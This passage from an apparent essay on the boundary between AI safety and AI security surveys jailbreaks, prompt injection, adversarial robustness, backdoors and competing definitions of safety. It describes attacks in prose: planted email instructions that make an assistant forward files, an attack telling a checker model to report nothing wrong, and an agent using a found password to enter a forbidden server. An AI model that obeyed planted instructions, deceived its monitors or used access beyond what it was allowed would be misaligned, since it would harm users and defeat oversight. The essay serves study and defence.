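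Other critics have objected that a training process, unlike a human attacker, does not think about how to get round a defence. That is a fair objection to treating every AI as an enemy, but it barely weakens the argument about judges, because trial and error is enough to find a judge's flaw.

### Safeguards that a hostile user can switch off

The remaining argument does assume that some people are malicious. A chatbot that refuses 99 out of 100 requests for weapons instructions will not stop 99 out of 100 people who want them, because they can reword the request and try again. Once somebody finds a wording that works, others can copy it. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) used 1,405 jailbreak templates that people had written and circulated. It also found that models' knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons was strongly correlated with their general ability,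 so a more capable model can reveal more dangerous information if its refusals fail. FAR.AI knew of no machine-learning system doing a non-trivial job that had ever withstood a well-resourced attack, and in later experiments researchers have kept finding attacks that work on language models.

Some people who worry about advanced AI regard misuse as a distraction. Ren and colleagues quote the view that nobody yet knows how to control such an AI, so it would kill everyone whether good or bad people built it. That objection depends on the forecast being right, and it does not apply to the weaker systems already in use. A harder objection to answer is that a security specialist could accept every step of the misuse argument and still call the problem security. The argument shows that someone must defend the safeguards, but the only reason it offers for calling this work "safety" is that the safeguards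 exist to protect the public.

### Attackers under all four headings

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* brought these arguments together in a research agenda. Two of its four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also co-written *Concrete Problems*. Hendrycks and colleagues defined the field as machine-learning research that makes adopting the technology more beneficial, with an emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks". This definition does not exclude intentional harm, and attackers appear under all four of the agenda's headings.

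The paper's robustness section covers resistance to both adversaries and rare events, such as a traffic officer holding a stop sign upside down. The authors hoped that one method might help with both. Monitoring includes spotting malicious users and finding backdoors, which are hidden faults that an attacker plants during training. A face-recognition system with a backdoor might let anybody wearing a particular piece of jewellery into a building. Yudkowsky had used "alignment" to mean nearly the whole problem, but here it is one of four headings and includes the need for judges that optimisers cannot fool.

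The last heading, systemic safety, goes furthest into security. It covers using machine learning to patch insecure code and detect cyberattacks. Hendrycks and colleagues reasoned that attackers could take control of an AI system through the ordinary software around it, that some models would be too dangerous to let thieves copy, and that AI might make hacking much easier. On this view, a researcher who writes a better intrusion detector for a power grid can be doing AI safety. Qi and colleagues single out the agenda for placing many security problems directly under safety, and contrast it with the more conservative scope of *Concrete Problems*.

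### Objections from safety researchers

Some people in the field did not want to work on resisting attackers, partly because many others already did. Despite its warnings, FAR.AI described adversarial robustness as an area that had received a lot of attention and made only modest progress. It was more excited about alignment methods that would still work when some of their components were exploitable, because few people were studying them. It also thought that a well-aligned main system would not necessarily be dangerous just because outsiders could exploit it, and worried mostly about judges and other helper systems.

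Much of the existing research also concerned a narrow problem, in which an attacker can change each image only within a small, fixed mathematical limit. Hendrycks and colleagues, who favoured robustness research, warned against concentrating on any one such simplification. Someone writing a malicious program, for example, only needs it to get past the detector and has no reason to make it look almost identical to a harmless one. Even the narrow problem was hard to solve. FAR.AI reported that a leading defence in 2022 could guarantee correct answers on 77.8% of images in a standard test against very small changes. Against changes three times as large, still invisible to people, the figure was 54.6%, lower than the 62% that a famous 2012 model had scored on unaltered images.

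The objection most relevant to the boundaries was that robustness is simply part of making AI work. Pushmeet Kohli, a research leader at DeepMind, made this point to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, using the same comparison to bridge building that Yudkowsky had used. Many safety researchers had also assumed that the problem would go away as systems became more capable. If so, companies would solve it for commercial reasons and safety researchers could work on other problems. FAR.AI doubted this, giving a 20% chance that somebody would solve adversarial robustness before AI transformed the world, 45% that somebody would solve it afterwards and 35% that nobody ever would.

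### Measuring whether robustness is a capability

Ren and colleagues tried to settle the question with data. They worried about "safetywashing", in which developers present ordinary capability improvements as progress on safety, and wanted to reserve "AI safety" for research goals that are empirically separable from making models more capable.

They gave 26 chat models a set of standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and rescaled the results so that each test had the same mean and variance. They then found the first principal component, the single direction along which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. A model's position along it was its capabilities score. For each safety test, they calculated the rank correlation between the models' safety scores and their capabilities scores. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two scores put the models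 in the same order. They treated anything under 40% as low. They used a similar method for image models, with ordinary classification accuracy as the measure of capability.

| Robustness test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ANLI (text questions selected to fool older models) | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE (typos, paraphrases and similar changes) | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ (stronger changes of the same kind) | 45.8% |
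| Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Jailbreaks written by another language model (TAP) | −42.8% |
| Jailbreaks calculated from a model's gradient (GCG) | −28.4% |
| Difficult natural photographs (ImageNet-A) | 97.9% |
| Images altered using the gradient (PGD) | −41.8% |

Both sides were therefore partly right. More capable models did better on the older tests, as the sceptics expected, but they resisted jailbreaks no better and on average somewhat worse. Two popular measures of alignment, based on whether people like a chatbot's answers, had correlations with capability of 78.7% and 62.1%. By the criterion of Ren and colleagues, resistance to jailbreaks thus qualified better as safety research than alignment did, at least as developers then measured it.

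The negative figures should be read with some caution. Ren and colleagues used other researchers' fixed sets of jailbreaks, not attacks designed for each model. The companies had also put different amounts of effort into training their models to refuse, which could easily affect a ranking of only 26 models. And a weak model may give an attacker nothing useful because it lacks the ability. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes a similar point about GPT-5, which might count as less safe than the primitive GPT-2 because it can help to design a weapon.

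Later work suggests that "robustness" was too broad a category for a meaningful correlation. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 as agents. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks when a user asks for them, and InjecAgent tests whether it obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in the material it reads. Both are scored out of 1, and higher scores are safer. Among the 18 models that completed the main tests, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score, 0.89, but scored only 0.32 on InjecAgent. GPT-4.1-nano had the best InjecAgent score, 0.94, but scored only 0.42 on AgentHarm. A company could therefore make its agents much better at resisting planted instructions without making them any better at refusing harmful requests from users.

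Wang and colleagues also show that small samples can mislead. With seven models, they found a strong trade-off between AgentHarm and a test of judging whether other agents had behaved safely (a correlation of −0.64), but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader problem across 56 tests and 53 models, where safety tests presented as measuring the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. The 2024 result is still good evidence that greater capability did not automatically bring resistance to jailbreaks, but it cannot establish a general law about robustness.

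### The three cases under this view

In case A, the jailbreak is a safety failure whatever the chatbot was "trying" to do. It would fall under robustness in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, and also under monitoring if the company should have noticed the misuse.

Case B is also a robustness failure, since the hidden text in the email is an adversary's input. But the results from Wang and colleagues are a reason to treat it as a different problem from case A. Training the assistant to refuse harmful requests may do nothing to protect a user whose assistant obeys a stranger's email, because forwarding a file is an ordinary request.

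Case C has no adversary, so researchers who think of robustness as resistance to people would classify it as an alignment problem. Yudkowsky's emphasis on optimisation makes it more like case B. An agent looking for any way to finish its task will try routes its designers never considered, and it can find gaps such as a working password in an old file. A designer with a security mindset would not rely on the agent to leave the password alone.

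## The view that prompt attacks are a security problem

Spammers were fooling email filters long before AI safety researchers took an interest in adversarial examples. Security specialists therefore already had a method for such problems, which starts with a threat model. Many of them see prompt attacks as another problem of this kind, though they disagree about how much jailbreaks matter.

### The demand for a realistic attacker

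By 2018 researchers had published dozens of defences against adversarial examples, many of them presented as security work. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complained that this work mostly concerned "abstract, toy games that do not relate to any specific security concern". Ian Goodfellow, one of the five authors, had co-written an early paper on adversarial examples, so the criticism came partly from within the field.

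In the standard game, the attacker receives a randomly chosen photograph *x* with its correct label *y*. The attacker may add any change *δ* whose size is below a small limit *ε*, and tries to make the model's error, *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*), as large as possible. Well over fifty papers used roughly these rules. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need their changes to be undetectable, and found no convincing example.

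The usual justification was that an attacker could subtly alter a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. But the attacker could more easily knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. A model that resists subtle tampering but misreads unaltered signs more often might well make the roads more dangerous.

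Gilmer and colleagues preferred scenarios such as someone trying to stream a pay-per-view boxing match illegally, despite software that recognises copyrighted video. The pirate has to show this particular match and keep it watchable, but has no reason to keep changes to the video small, because viewers who have not paid will tolerate strange cropping or a large border. Real pirates already make such changes, sometimes by filming a television screen, and a defence that resists only invisible changes would not stop them.

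The scenario specifies what the attacker wants, what they can change and what they must leave alone. Gilmer and colleagues also wanted researchers to state what the attacker knows about the model and who moves first. If the attacker has to commit to a method first, the defender can collect examples of the attack and train a new model on them. If the defender moves first, the attacker can study the defence and design an attack to beat it. Many papers left this unclear, and other researchers had already shown that 18 published defences were weaker than reported.

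This standard affects the boundary between the fields because it defines an adversarial input as one that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. The input itself need not be unusual. Researchers could still study tiny changes to images for other reasons, such as making models more accurate, but Gilmer and colleagues wanted them to state those reasons and measure success accordingly. On this view, some of the robustness research that safety researchers had welcomed was not security research.

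### How prompt injection got its name

A realistic attacker is much easier to imagine for a language model, because the attacker only has to write something. Riley Goodside's first examples hijacked translation requests to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Goodside then added a warning to the instructions that the text might contain tricks, but the attacks still worked. Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and called it "a form of security exploit". The company Preamble had probably found the problem earlier but did not publicise it at first, according to Schulhoff (2024) in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*.

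SQL injection exploits carelessly built database commands. Suppose a website looks up a visitor by joining the fixed text "find the user whose name is" to whatever the visitor types. A visitor can type a quotation mark, which closes the name, and then a command to delete the table of users. The database receives one string and carries out both commands. The standard fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a gap for the name and sends the name separately.

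Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with one channel for instructions and another for data. But one of OpenAI's models already accepted instructions and input separately, and attacks in the input still worked. Some people suggested asking a second model to check for attacks. Marco Buono replied with an attack that also instructed the checker to report that nothing was wrong, which it did. Four days after naming the problem, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". By April 2023 he thought the two-channel solution was extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, given how language models were then designed.

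In 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). By December 2025, the NCSC's David C was worried that this comparison could lead experienced web programmers to expect a fix like the one for SQL injection. The available defences, such as training a model to prioritise its instructions or marking which part of a prompt is data, can make attacks harder but cannot rule them out.

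The NCSC post offers a different comparison, taken from older security literature, the "confused deputy". This is a program with special privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. Programmers can normally fix such a program, but David C called language models "inherently confusable". David C advised designers to assume that some attacks will succeed, consider what an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can use, and limit those tools with ordinary software that does not depend on the model's judgement. One simple rule, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, an assistant reading a stranger's email could not send the user's files anywhere. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor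 use for a language model.

The analogy with SQL injection therefore explains what causes prompt injection much better than how to fix it. Willison was still using it to explain the cause in his August 2025 talk *The Lethal Trifecta*.

### Who gets hurt

Willison's definitions of prompt injection and jailbreaking depend on whether an application joins trusted text to untrusted text, but he cared about the distinction because the two attacks can cause different harms. In March 2024 he wrote that the most common harm from jailbreaking was embarrassment, when someone tricks a chatbot into saying something outrageous and posts a screenshot. At worst the chatbot might help a user commit a crime they could not otherwise have committed, but he had not heard of a real example. He was writing about much weaker models than today's. The damage from prompt injection depends on what the application can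 access, which for a personal assistant might include the user's email and passwords.

Confusing the two attacks can lead a company to buy the wrong defence. A detector trained on known jailbreaks may block a request for a napalm recipe in the style of a grandmother's bedtime story, but let through an email asking the assistant to find the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address. The email's request is an attack only because of who wrote it, and a filter for harmful content does not check that.

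Willison also worried that people who dislike safety filters dismiss protection against prompt injection as more censorship. They want models that will explain how to "kill" a process on a server without objecting to the word. He answered that anyone who wants a trustworthy assistant needs the protection, whatever they think of filters. But he admitted that prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap. Many chat applications put some of their safety rules in the developer's prompt, so a user can sometimes jailbreak a system by injection.

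In 2022, users usually carried out prompt attacks themselves, sometimes just for fun. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that users could also be the victims. An attacker could place instructions in material that an application was likely to retrieve, such as a web page, an email or a code library, and so influence the model without having access to it. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications they built. They compared processing retrieved text to running a program from a stranger, which security specialists have long warned against.

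Greshake and colleagues grouped the possible consequences under headings adapted from existing lists of cyber threats, so that the scheme would outlast any particular attack technique. Manipulated content is a less familiar security problem than the other headings, which are information theft, fraud, intrusion, malware and loss of service. An attacker might get an assistant to summarize a document falsely or hide certain sources, and users may believe the assistant because it sounds impartial. Chatbots also give false summaries without any interference, and people usually call that a safety or reliability problem.

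### Prompt attacks in the security catalogues

Standards bodies included prompt attacks in the security literature, although not all of them adopted Willison's distinction. Infosecurity Magazine reported that practitioners again ranked prompt injection first in the third edition of OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications, published on 4 August 2026. According to SC Media, OWASP at first tied the term closely to jailbreaks. By 2025 it separated direct from indirect injection, but its definition covered any prompt that changes a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways, including one that persuades a chatbot to ignore its safety rules.

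MITRE, an American nonprofit that catalogues hacking techniques, has separate entries for prompt injection and jailbreaking in its ATLAS database. A summary hosted by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists prompt injection as a way to gain initial access to a system and describes jailbreaking as using injection to make a model ignore its guardrails. Under NIST's guide, whose latest edition dates from March 2025, a single message can count as both. The three organisations disagree about how the attacks are related, but all treat both as attacks on a system. In October 2025, OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem".

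NIST's broader framework for managing AI risks lists safety and security as separate characteristics of a trustworthy system. Qi and colleagues point out that it refers readers to transport and healthcare for lessons about safety, and to NIST's cybersecurity framework for security. An engineer who looks up prompt injection under "security" will therefore find different advice from one who looks under "safety".

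OWASP's list also includes risks that need no attacker. The ten entries in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* include data poisoning and supply-chain risks, which are clearly security problems, but also "excessive agency" and misinformation, which a model can produce without being attacked. Security specialists seem to be extending their field to failures that safety researchers also claim, which in Gieryn's terms is expansion. Because so few incidents have been recorded, the ranking mainly reflects practitioners' judgement. That judgement may still be right, but Gilmer and colleagues would probably want to know more about who is carrying out these attacks and why.

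### Guardrails as something to protect

Qi and colleagues argued that a jailbreak is a security failure even if the answer it produces harms nobody, because the guardrail it breaks is itself a critical part of the system. They were replying to critics of jailbreak research, who often pointed out that a chatbot's instructions for building a bomb were naive and impractical.

Qi and colleagues base their argument on the three properties that information security traditionally protects. Confidentiality means keeping restricted information from people who should not have it. Integrity means that a system does its intended job without unauthorised manipulation. Availability means that the system works when people need it. A chatbot's intended job includes refusing certain requests, so a jailbreak violates its integrity. Qi and colleagues also classify prompt injection as an integrity violation,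 though an attack that sends a user's chat history to a stranger violates confidentiality too.

Qi and colleagues thought researchers could treat attacks on guardrails as "a self-contained security game", just as someone can study whether a lock resists picking without knowing what is in the safe. They hoped researchers would learn to defend the guardrails while the stakes were moderate, so that the defences would be ready by the time models could give dangerous help.

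A self-contained game is close to what Gilmer and colleagues had criticised in 2018. Jailbreaks meet their standard better than invisible changes to photographs do, since real people attempt them and can type whatever they like. But with the weak models of the time, it was often hard to name an attacker who would gain much from the answer. Gilmer and colleagues preferred real threats but allowed for hypothetical future ones. The case for protecting guardrails therefore rests largely on a forecast that models will become more dangerous. Classifying jailbreaks as a security problem also does not establish how much effort they deserve compared with other security problems, such as protecting users' email.

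Classifying prompt attacks as a security problem changes how people judge a defence. Developers typically train a model to refuse a large collection of forbidden requests, which lowers its average failure rate on similar requests. An attacker looks for requests that the collection missed. Willison expressed the security specialist's view when he called a 99% success rate "a failing grade".

A filter that stops 99% of bad requests prevents nearly all accidents, such as innocent questions that happen to draw out something harmful. But an attacker who sends 500 different requests, each with an independent 1% chance of success, will get at least one through about 99.3% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993). Real attempts are not independent, but an attacker can also learn from the failures. Researchers who have attacked published defences have mostly confirmed Willison's pessimism.

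Qi and colleagues did not conclude that such a filter is worthless. Safety training reduced accidental harm, although some people dismissed it because jailbreaks defeated it. Evaluators could measure its effect on accidents separately from its resistance to jailbreaks. A company might reject a cheap measure that would have prevented many accidents if it cares only about determined attackers, or release a model that a criminal can easily exploit if it cares only about accidents.

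Qi and colleagues also divided a single incident between the fields. If an attacker breaks a guardrail and the model then helps to injure someone, they count the break as a security failure and the injury as a safety failure. Case A, the jailbroken chatbot, can therefore belong to both fields, though this would not settle which team should have prevented the break.

### Sorting by intent

To divide safety from security more cleanly, Lin and colleagues define AI safety as a system's ability to "avoid causing unintended harmful outcomes" despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings. They define AI security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations while preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability. A security problem requires an asset worth protecting, an adversary and a vulnerability the adversary can exploit.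 A self-driving car that is safe in ordinary traffic is insecure if hackers can take control of it, and a medical system that keeps its records secure is unsafe if it is biased.

Case B, the hijacked email assistant, easily fits the definition of security. The user's files are the asset, the sender is the adversary, and the vulnerability is that the model follows instructions in text from strangers. The same vulnerability can also cause problems without an adversary. In June 2024 Willison described a chatbot someone had built to answer questions from the manual for Willison's software. When asked about the meaning of life, it replied as a witty gerbil. The chatbot had retrieved a passage from the manual's release notes as the closest match to the question, and that passage contained a sample prompt telling a model to pretend to be a witty gerbil. Willison called this an accidental prompt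 injection.

Under Lin and colleagues' definitions, the gerbil is a safety problem and the hijacked assistant is a security problem, although both systems failed in the same way. Their example of Alice and Bob suggests that security should take the lead, because the code that protects Alice and Bob's messages against Eve also detects random noise. Likewise, a model that reliably ignored planted instructions would also ignore accidental ones, so security specialists could plausibly handle both. Safety researchers who fixed only the accidents might leave the model open to attacks.

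Case A is harder to classify. Lin and colleagues list jailbreaking by attackers under security, but they list avoiding "inherently harmful instructions" under safety. A chatbot therefore has a safety problem if it gives out a nerve-agent recipe on request, and a security problem if it does so only after a trick. Suppose a student tries the trick to see whether it works, then posts the recipe as a joke, and somebody else uses it. This is a security failure because the student deliberately attacked the filter, and also a safety failure because the student never intended the harm. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that misuse often lies where the two fields meet, but their test gives two answers here because their definition of security depends on the intention to attack and their definition of safety depends on the intention to harm.

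In case C, an agent logs in to a forbidden server. The case involves an asset and a vulnerability but no adversary, so Lin and colleagues would call it a safety problem. Yet a security team could have prevented it by following the NCSC's advice to restrict a model's tools with ordinary software, because such a restriction works whatever led the agent to try the password.

### When curious users and attackers type the same words

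The student in case A points to a more basic objection. Curious people and criminals can send a chatbot exactly the same message and receive the same answer. Qi and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that failed publicly in 2016 after users fed it provocative messages, some just for amusement. Similarly, days after Willison named prompt injection, people delighted in hijacking a recruitment company's Twitter bot that replied to posts about remote work. One person got it to announce that it would overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

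An engineer cannot see motives in the text, and may never learn them. A harmless person can also discover a trick that a dangerous person copies. Sorting by intent is not much help to a team that has to decide today who will fix a fault, though it may suit a court that has time to investigate.

Security specialists can answer this objection and still treat prompt attacks as their problem. They can prepare for the worst person who might plausibly send a message, whoever actually sent it, just as banks lock their vaults without knowing who is a thief. Qi and colleagues' argument about guardrails works the same way, since a guardrail has failed whoever got round it. On this view, an input is a security problem if someone who meant harm could have chosen it. The student's jailbreak meets that test, and so does the gerbil case, because an attacker could have planted the sample prompt deliberately.

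But dropping intent makes security very broad. Lin and colleagues call it a safety problem when a medical system misreads an X-ray because of a flaw in the image. An attacker could presumably add such a flaw on purpose, so the misreading would also count as a security problem, as would most other errors that depend on a system's input. Some security specialists accept this and treat AI safety as part of AI security. Requiring a realistic attacker, as Gilmer and colleagues do, would narrow the claim. To call the X-ray error a security problem, someone would have to identify a person who would gain from the wrong diagnosis, could tamper with the image, and had no easier way to get the same result, such as changing the written report.

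## The view that AI safety covers every harm from AI

Two groups of writers think AI safety should start from the harm, whatever caused it. A misread X-ray, for example, can hurt a patient whether someone tampered with the image or the scanner had a fault. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini want the field to include all research that aims to reduce harm from AI. The other group comes from system safety, the engineering tradition that treats accidents as products of a whole system, including people and organisations. These engineers think "safety" already has an established meaning and that AI researchers use the word for something else.

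Both groups object to a division that largely reflects how the fields began. As Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) recount in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, AI safety formed around the fear that AI might escape human control. Research on fairness in machine learning began separately, among data-mining specialists, and grew after the news organisation ProPublica reported racial inequalities in software that courts used in pretrial detention decisions. Dean and colleagues advised readers not to take the fields' names too seriously, since both communities agreed that AI systems should be safe and fair.

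### Any research that aims to reduce harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or deployment of AI systems. Research on biased hiring software or lost privacy therefore qualifies on the same terms as research on bioterrorism or AI systems that resist human control. Because the definition includes development, it also covers harm that occurs before anyone uses a system, such as harm to the workers who prepare its training data.

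The definition still excludes some work. A philosopher might ask whether a government can legitimately let a machine make certain decisions, even if the machine harms nobody. A bank might owe a rejected applicant an explanation simply because people deserve one. Designing AI to give citizens new forms of political representation is meant to do good rather than prevent harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini put all of these outside AI safety, though they allow a project to belong to several fields at once.

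They expect many AI safety researchers to agree with the definition but think the field often behaves as if it were false. To explain this, they use the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a manifest concept, which people believe they are applying, and an operative concept, which determines how they apply a word in practice. For example, a restaurant owner might sincerely say that a "regular" is anyone who comes every week (the manifest concept) but keep the regulars' table for friends (the operative concept).

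For the manifest concept, Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote general definitions from CSET, the American government's AI Safety Institute and Wikipedia, among others. For the operative concept, they note that the same Wikipedia article later describes the field as particularly concerned with existential risks. They also quote the Alignment Forum's explanation that it exists because powerful misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has faced. They call this narrower usage the Catastrophic Conception. *Alignment and Safety Part One*, an insider's account on LessWrong, similarly describes "AI safety" becoming shorthand for preventing existential catastrophe.

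This evidence consists mainly of selected quotations, some of which can be read in other ways. Harding and Kirk-Giannini treat the "long-tail risks" in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* as roughly equivalent to catastrophic risks, but that agenda's examples of rare events include a traffic officer holding a stop sign upside down. They also quote the researcher Richard Ngo, who wrote about "AGI safety", meaning the safety of AI with general, human-like abilities. They take this as another name for the whole field, but Ngo could have meant only part of it. The quotations do show that prominent people and organisations often introduce AI safety by talking about catastrophe, but they are weaker evidence of what most researchers in the field work on.

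### Why not restrict the field?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept of "AI safety" would be best to have, using a method philosophers call conceptual engineering. They do not claim to have discovered what the term really means. They judge a concept by whether it explains why the field's central projects belong together and whether using it would help to reduce harm from AI.

On the first test, they argue that harm reduction connects technical work on spotting unusual inputs to philosophical work on whether AI systems would seek power. Restricting the field to future catastrophes would cut out much of its central research, since most experiments use existing models and apply to both large and small harms. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in the text it learned from.

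For the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first chooses projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent, the second considers only future catastrophes, and the third accepts only engineering methods. They expect the first to prevent the most harm because it never rejects a useful project or ignores a knowledgeable expert for being in the wrong category.

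They also argue that the Catastrophic Conception could lead to gatekeeping. Suppose two teams run nearly identical experiments on today's models. Under this conception, each team has to argue that its results will carry over to much more powerful systems. Researchers who already worry about those systems will make that argument, but others may not think to. The field would then admit one team and exclude the other for reasons unrelated to the experiments.

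The gatekeeping argument seems stronger to me than the comparison of communities, which assumes much of what it sets out to prove.

The example assumes that the first community chooses well what to work on. A real field with a broad name might follow fashion instead, and a narrow field might prevent more harm because its members know their subject thoroughly.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also resist treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, an idea they find in a 2023 proposal by Laura Weidinger and colleagues to unite ethics and safety researchers under that discipline. Safety engineers identify hazards, estimate how likely they are and recommend ways to reduce them. Much AI safety research fits this pattern, including work on adversarial robustness. But if the field required these methods, it would exclude Bostrom's argument that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to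 acquire resources, as well as proposals to license AI models according to the computing power used in training. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept engineering methods but object to excluding everyone who uses other methods, particularly since traditional engineering has no equivalent of an autonomous AI agent.

### What safety means to a safety engineer

System-safety specialists worry more about how AI researchers have used the word "safety" than about whom the field excludes. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) reports that Roel Dobbe argued in 2022 for continually applying the lessons of safety science to AI. It also cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Dobbe, as part of a growing literature that brings a wider range of risks into safety evaluations.

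Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has worked at OpenAI, made a more detailed complaint in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (March 2023), which separates alignment, safety and security. Alignment is whether a system does what people want, which engineers would call meeting a requirement. Safety is whether the system harms people, property or the environment, even when it does what people want. Security is whether something outside the system can harm it.

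Khlaaf illustrates the difference between alignment and safety with a self-driving car. One requirement is that the car should get into the correct lane before a turn. A car could meet this requirement while forcing other drivers to brake or swerve. Engineers therefore add a safety requirement that the car must not cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, slow down or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. They arrive at this rule by studying how a car that meets its original requirement could still hurt someone.

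Khlaaf says AI developers can "abdicate safety" when they equate it with whether a system meets its intent. Boyan Milanov, Khlaaf's colleague at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, similarly said in September 2026 that relying on companies to regulate themselves and ensure alignment would "never be reliable enough to replace proper safety". The notes to *Computer Says Kill*, a podcast episode featuring Khlaaf, go further and accuse the industry of trying to redefine and shrink an established field.

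The complaint is fair against anyone who treats an aligned system as automatically safe. It applies less to Christiano, who used "AI safety" more broadly than "alignment". Once engineers have written down the rule about other drivers, they want the car to follow it, so a well-aligned car would. Khlaaf's distinction is most useful as advice about how to find such rules. Even designers with excellent values will overlook some of the ways a complex system can cause harm, so somebody has to look for them deliberately.

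That search starts with hazards, and engineers rate each one by severity and probability. One hazard Khlaaf uses as an example is a language model whose biased answers disproportionately harm or benefit some groups. Khlaaf rates its severity as "critical" and its likelihood as "occasional", meaning between one in 1,000 and one in ten. Engineers can therefore assess bias like any other hazard, with no need for a separate discipline of AI ethics.

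The ratings depend on where people use the system. A self-driving car may be safe on a motorway in clear weather but dangerous on city streets, and aviation regulators approve particular designs under particular requirements, not vehicles in general. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess the safety of a general-purpose chatbot for every conceivable use, and that evaluators should define each application and assess it separately. This is a serious objection to safety tests that give a model one overall score.

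Khlaaf also disputes AI companies' use of the term "red teaming". In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use the term for probing a model for harmful answers and then updating the model. Khlaaf classifies this as safety work because it explores what harm the model could do without measuring how ready the model is to withstand an attack. Khlaaf thinks "boundary testing" or "stress testing" would be a better name. The safety classification fits a tester who asks for dangerous instructions and records the answer, but it fits less well when the tester is trying to get past a filter that the developer built to stop attackers.

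### Concept creep

Laura Fearnley and Ibrahim Habli, of the University of York, describe the changing meaning of "safety" without recommending a definition. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that the meanings of words for harm tend to expand. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant repeated, intentional aggression by more powerful children. It later came to include milder acts, such as unrepeated or unintentional ones, which Haslam calls vertical creep, and different kinds of behaviour, such as online intimidation, which he calls horizontal creep.

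Fearnley and Habli start from safety science, where a safe system poses no unacceptable risk to human health, property or the environment. Horizontal creep has extended safety to another kind of harm, systemic injustice, for example when hiring software disadvantages applicants because of their race or gender. Vertical creep has lowered the threshold for harm to health. Safety engineers traditionally counted severe psychological injuries such as trauma, but some AI researchers now include the lower mood of people who use social media compulsively.

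Fearnley and Habli also classify existential risk as horizontal creep. By the traditional engineering definition of safety, then, the catastrophes that many AI safety researchers consider the core of their field are as much an addition as bias is. This is debatable, because killing everyone plainly harms human health. Fearnley and Habli answer that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and of people's capacity to create value, which engineers did not traditionally assess.

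The word "creep" suggests that one community gradually broadened its own term. But Fearnley and Habli acknowledge that they are partly comparing safety in general with AI safety in particular, so some of the difference may come from two communities using the same word differently, without either having changed what it means by it.

Fearnley and Habli see advantages in expanding "safety" to cover more kinds of harm. In industries such as nuclear power, developers write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use. If "safety" might include discrimination or emotional distress, developers writing a safety case have to state which harms they considered and why. But Fearnley and Habli also warn that if everything is a safety issue, the concept could become "operationally meaningless".

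### What published safety research is about

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed the literature to test the association between AI safety and extinction. They searched two large academic databases for papers on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", along with terms for stages in a system's life. They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works. They removed papers that did not focus on AI, gave no clear safety motivation or concerned only one narrow application. That left 383 papers, with a cut-off date of 1 November 2023.

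Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the risks in these papers into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, which includes classifiers that fail because of mislabelled training data. A lack of monitoring came second, and includes the difficulty of seeing how a model reaches its answers. Adversarial attacks ranked sixth. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which contained the papers that directly discussed existential risk. Kasirzadeh (2025) wrote in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, an article about the review, that only "a very small fraction" of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction, while roughly two-thirds proposed or tested practical remedies.

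The review shows that researchers have done a great deal of safety work without taking any position on extinction. It does not show how people who call themselves AI safety researchers divide their time. It left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the discussion of advanced AI takes place. Searching for "robust" also brings in studies of noisy data by researchers who may never have thought of themselves as part of AI safety. And a paper on badly specified rewards can be motivated by concern about extinction without mentioning it.

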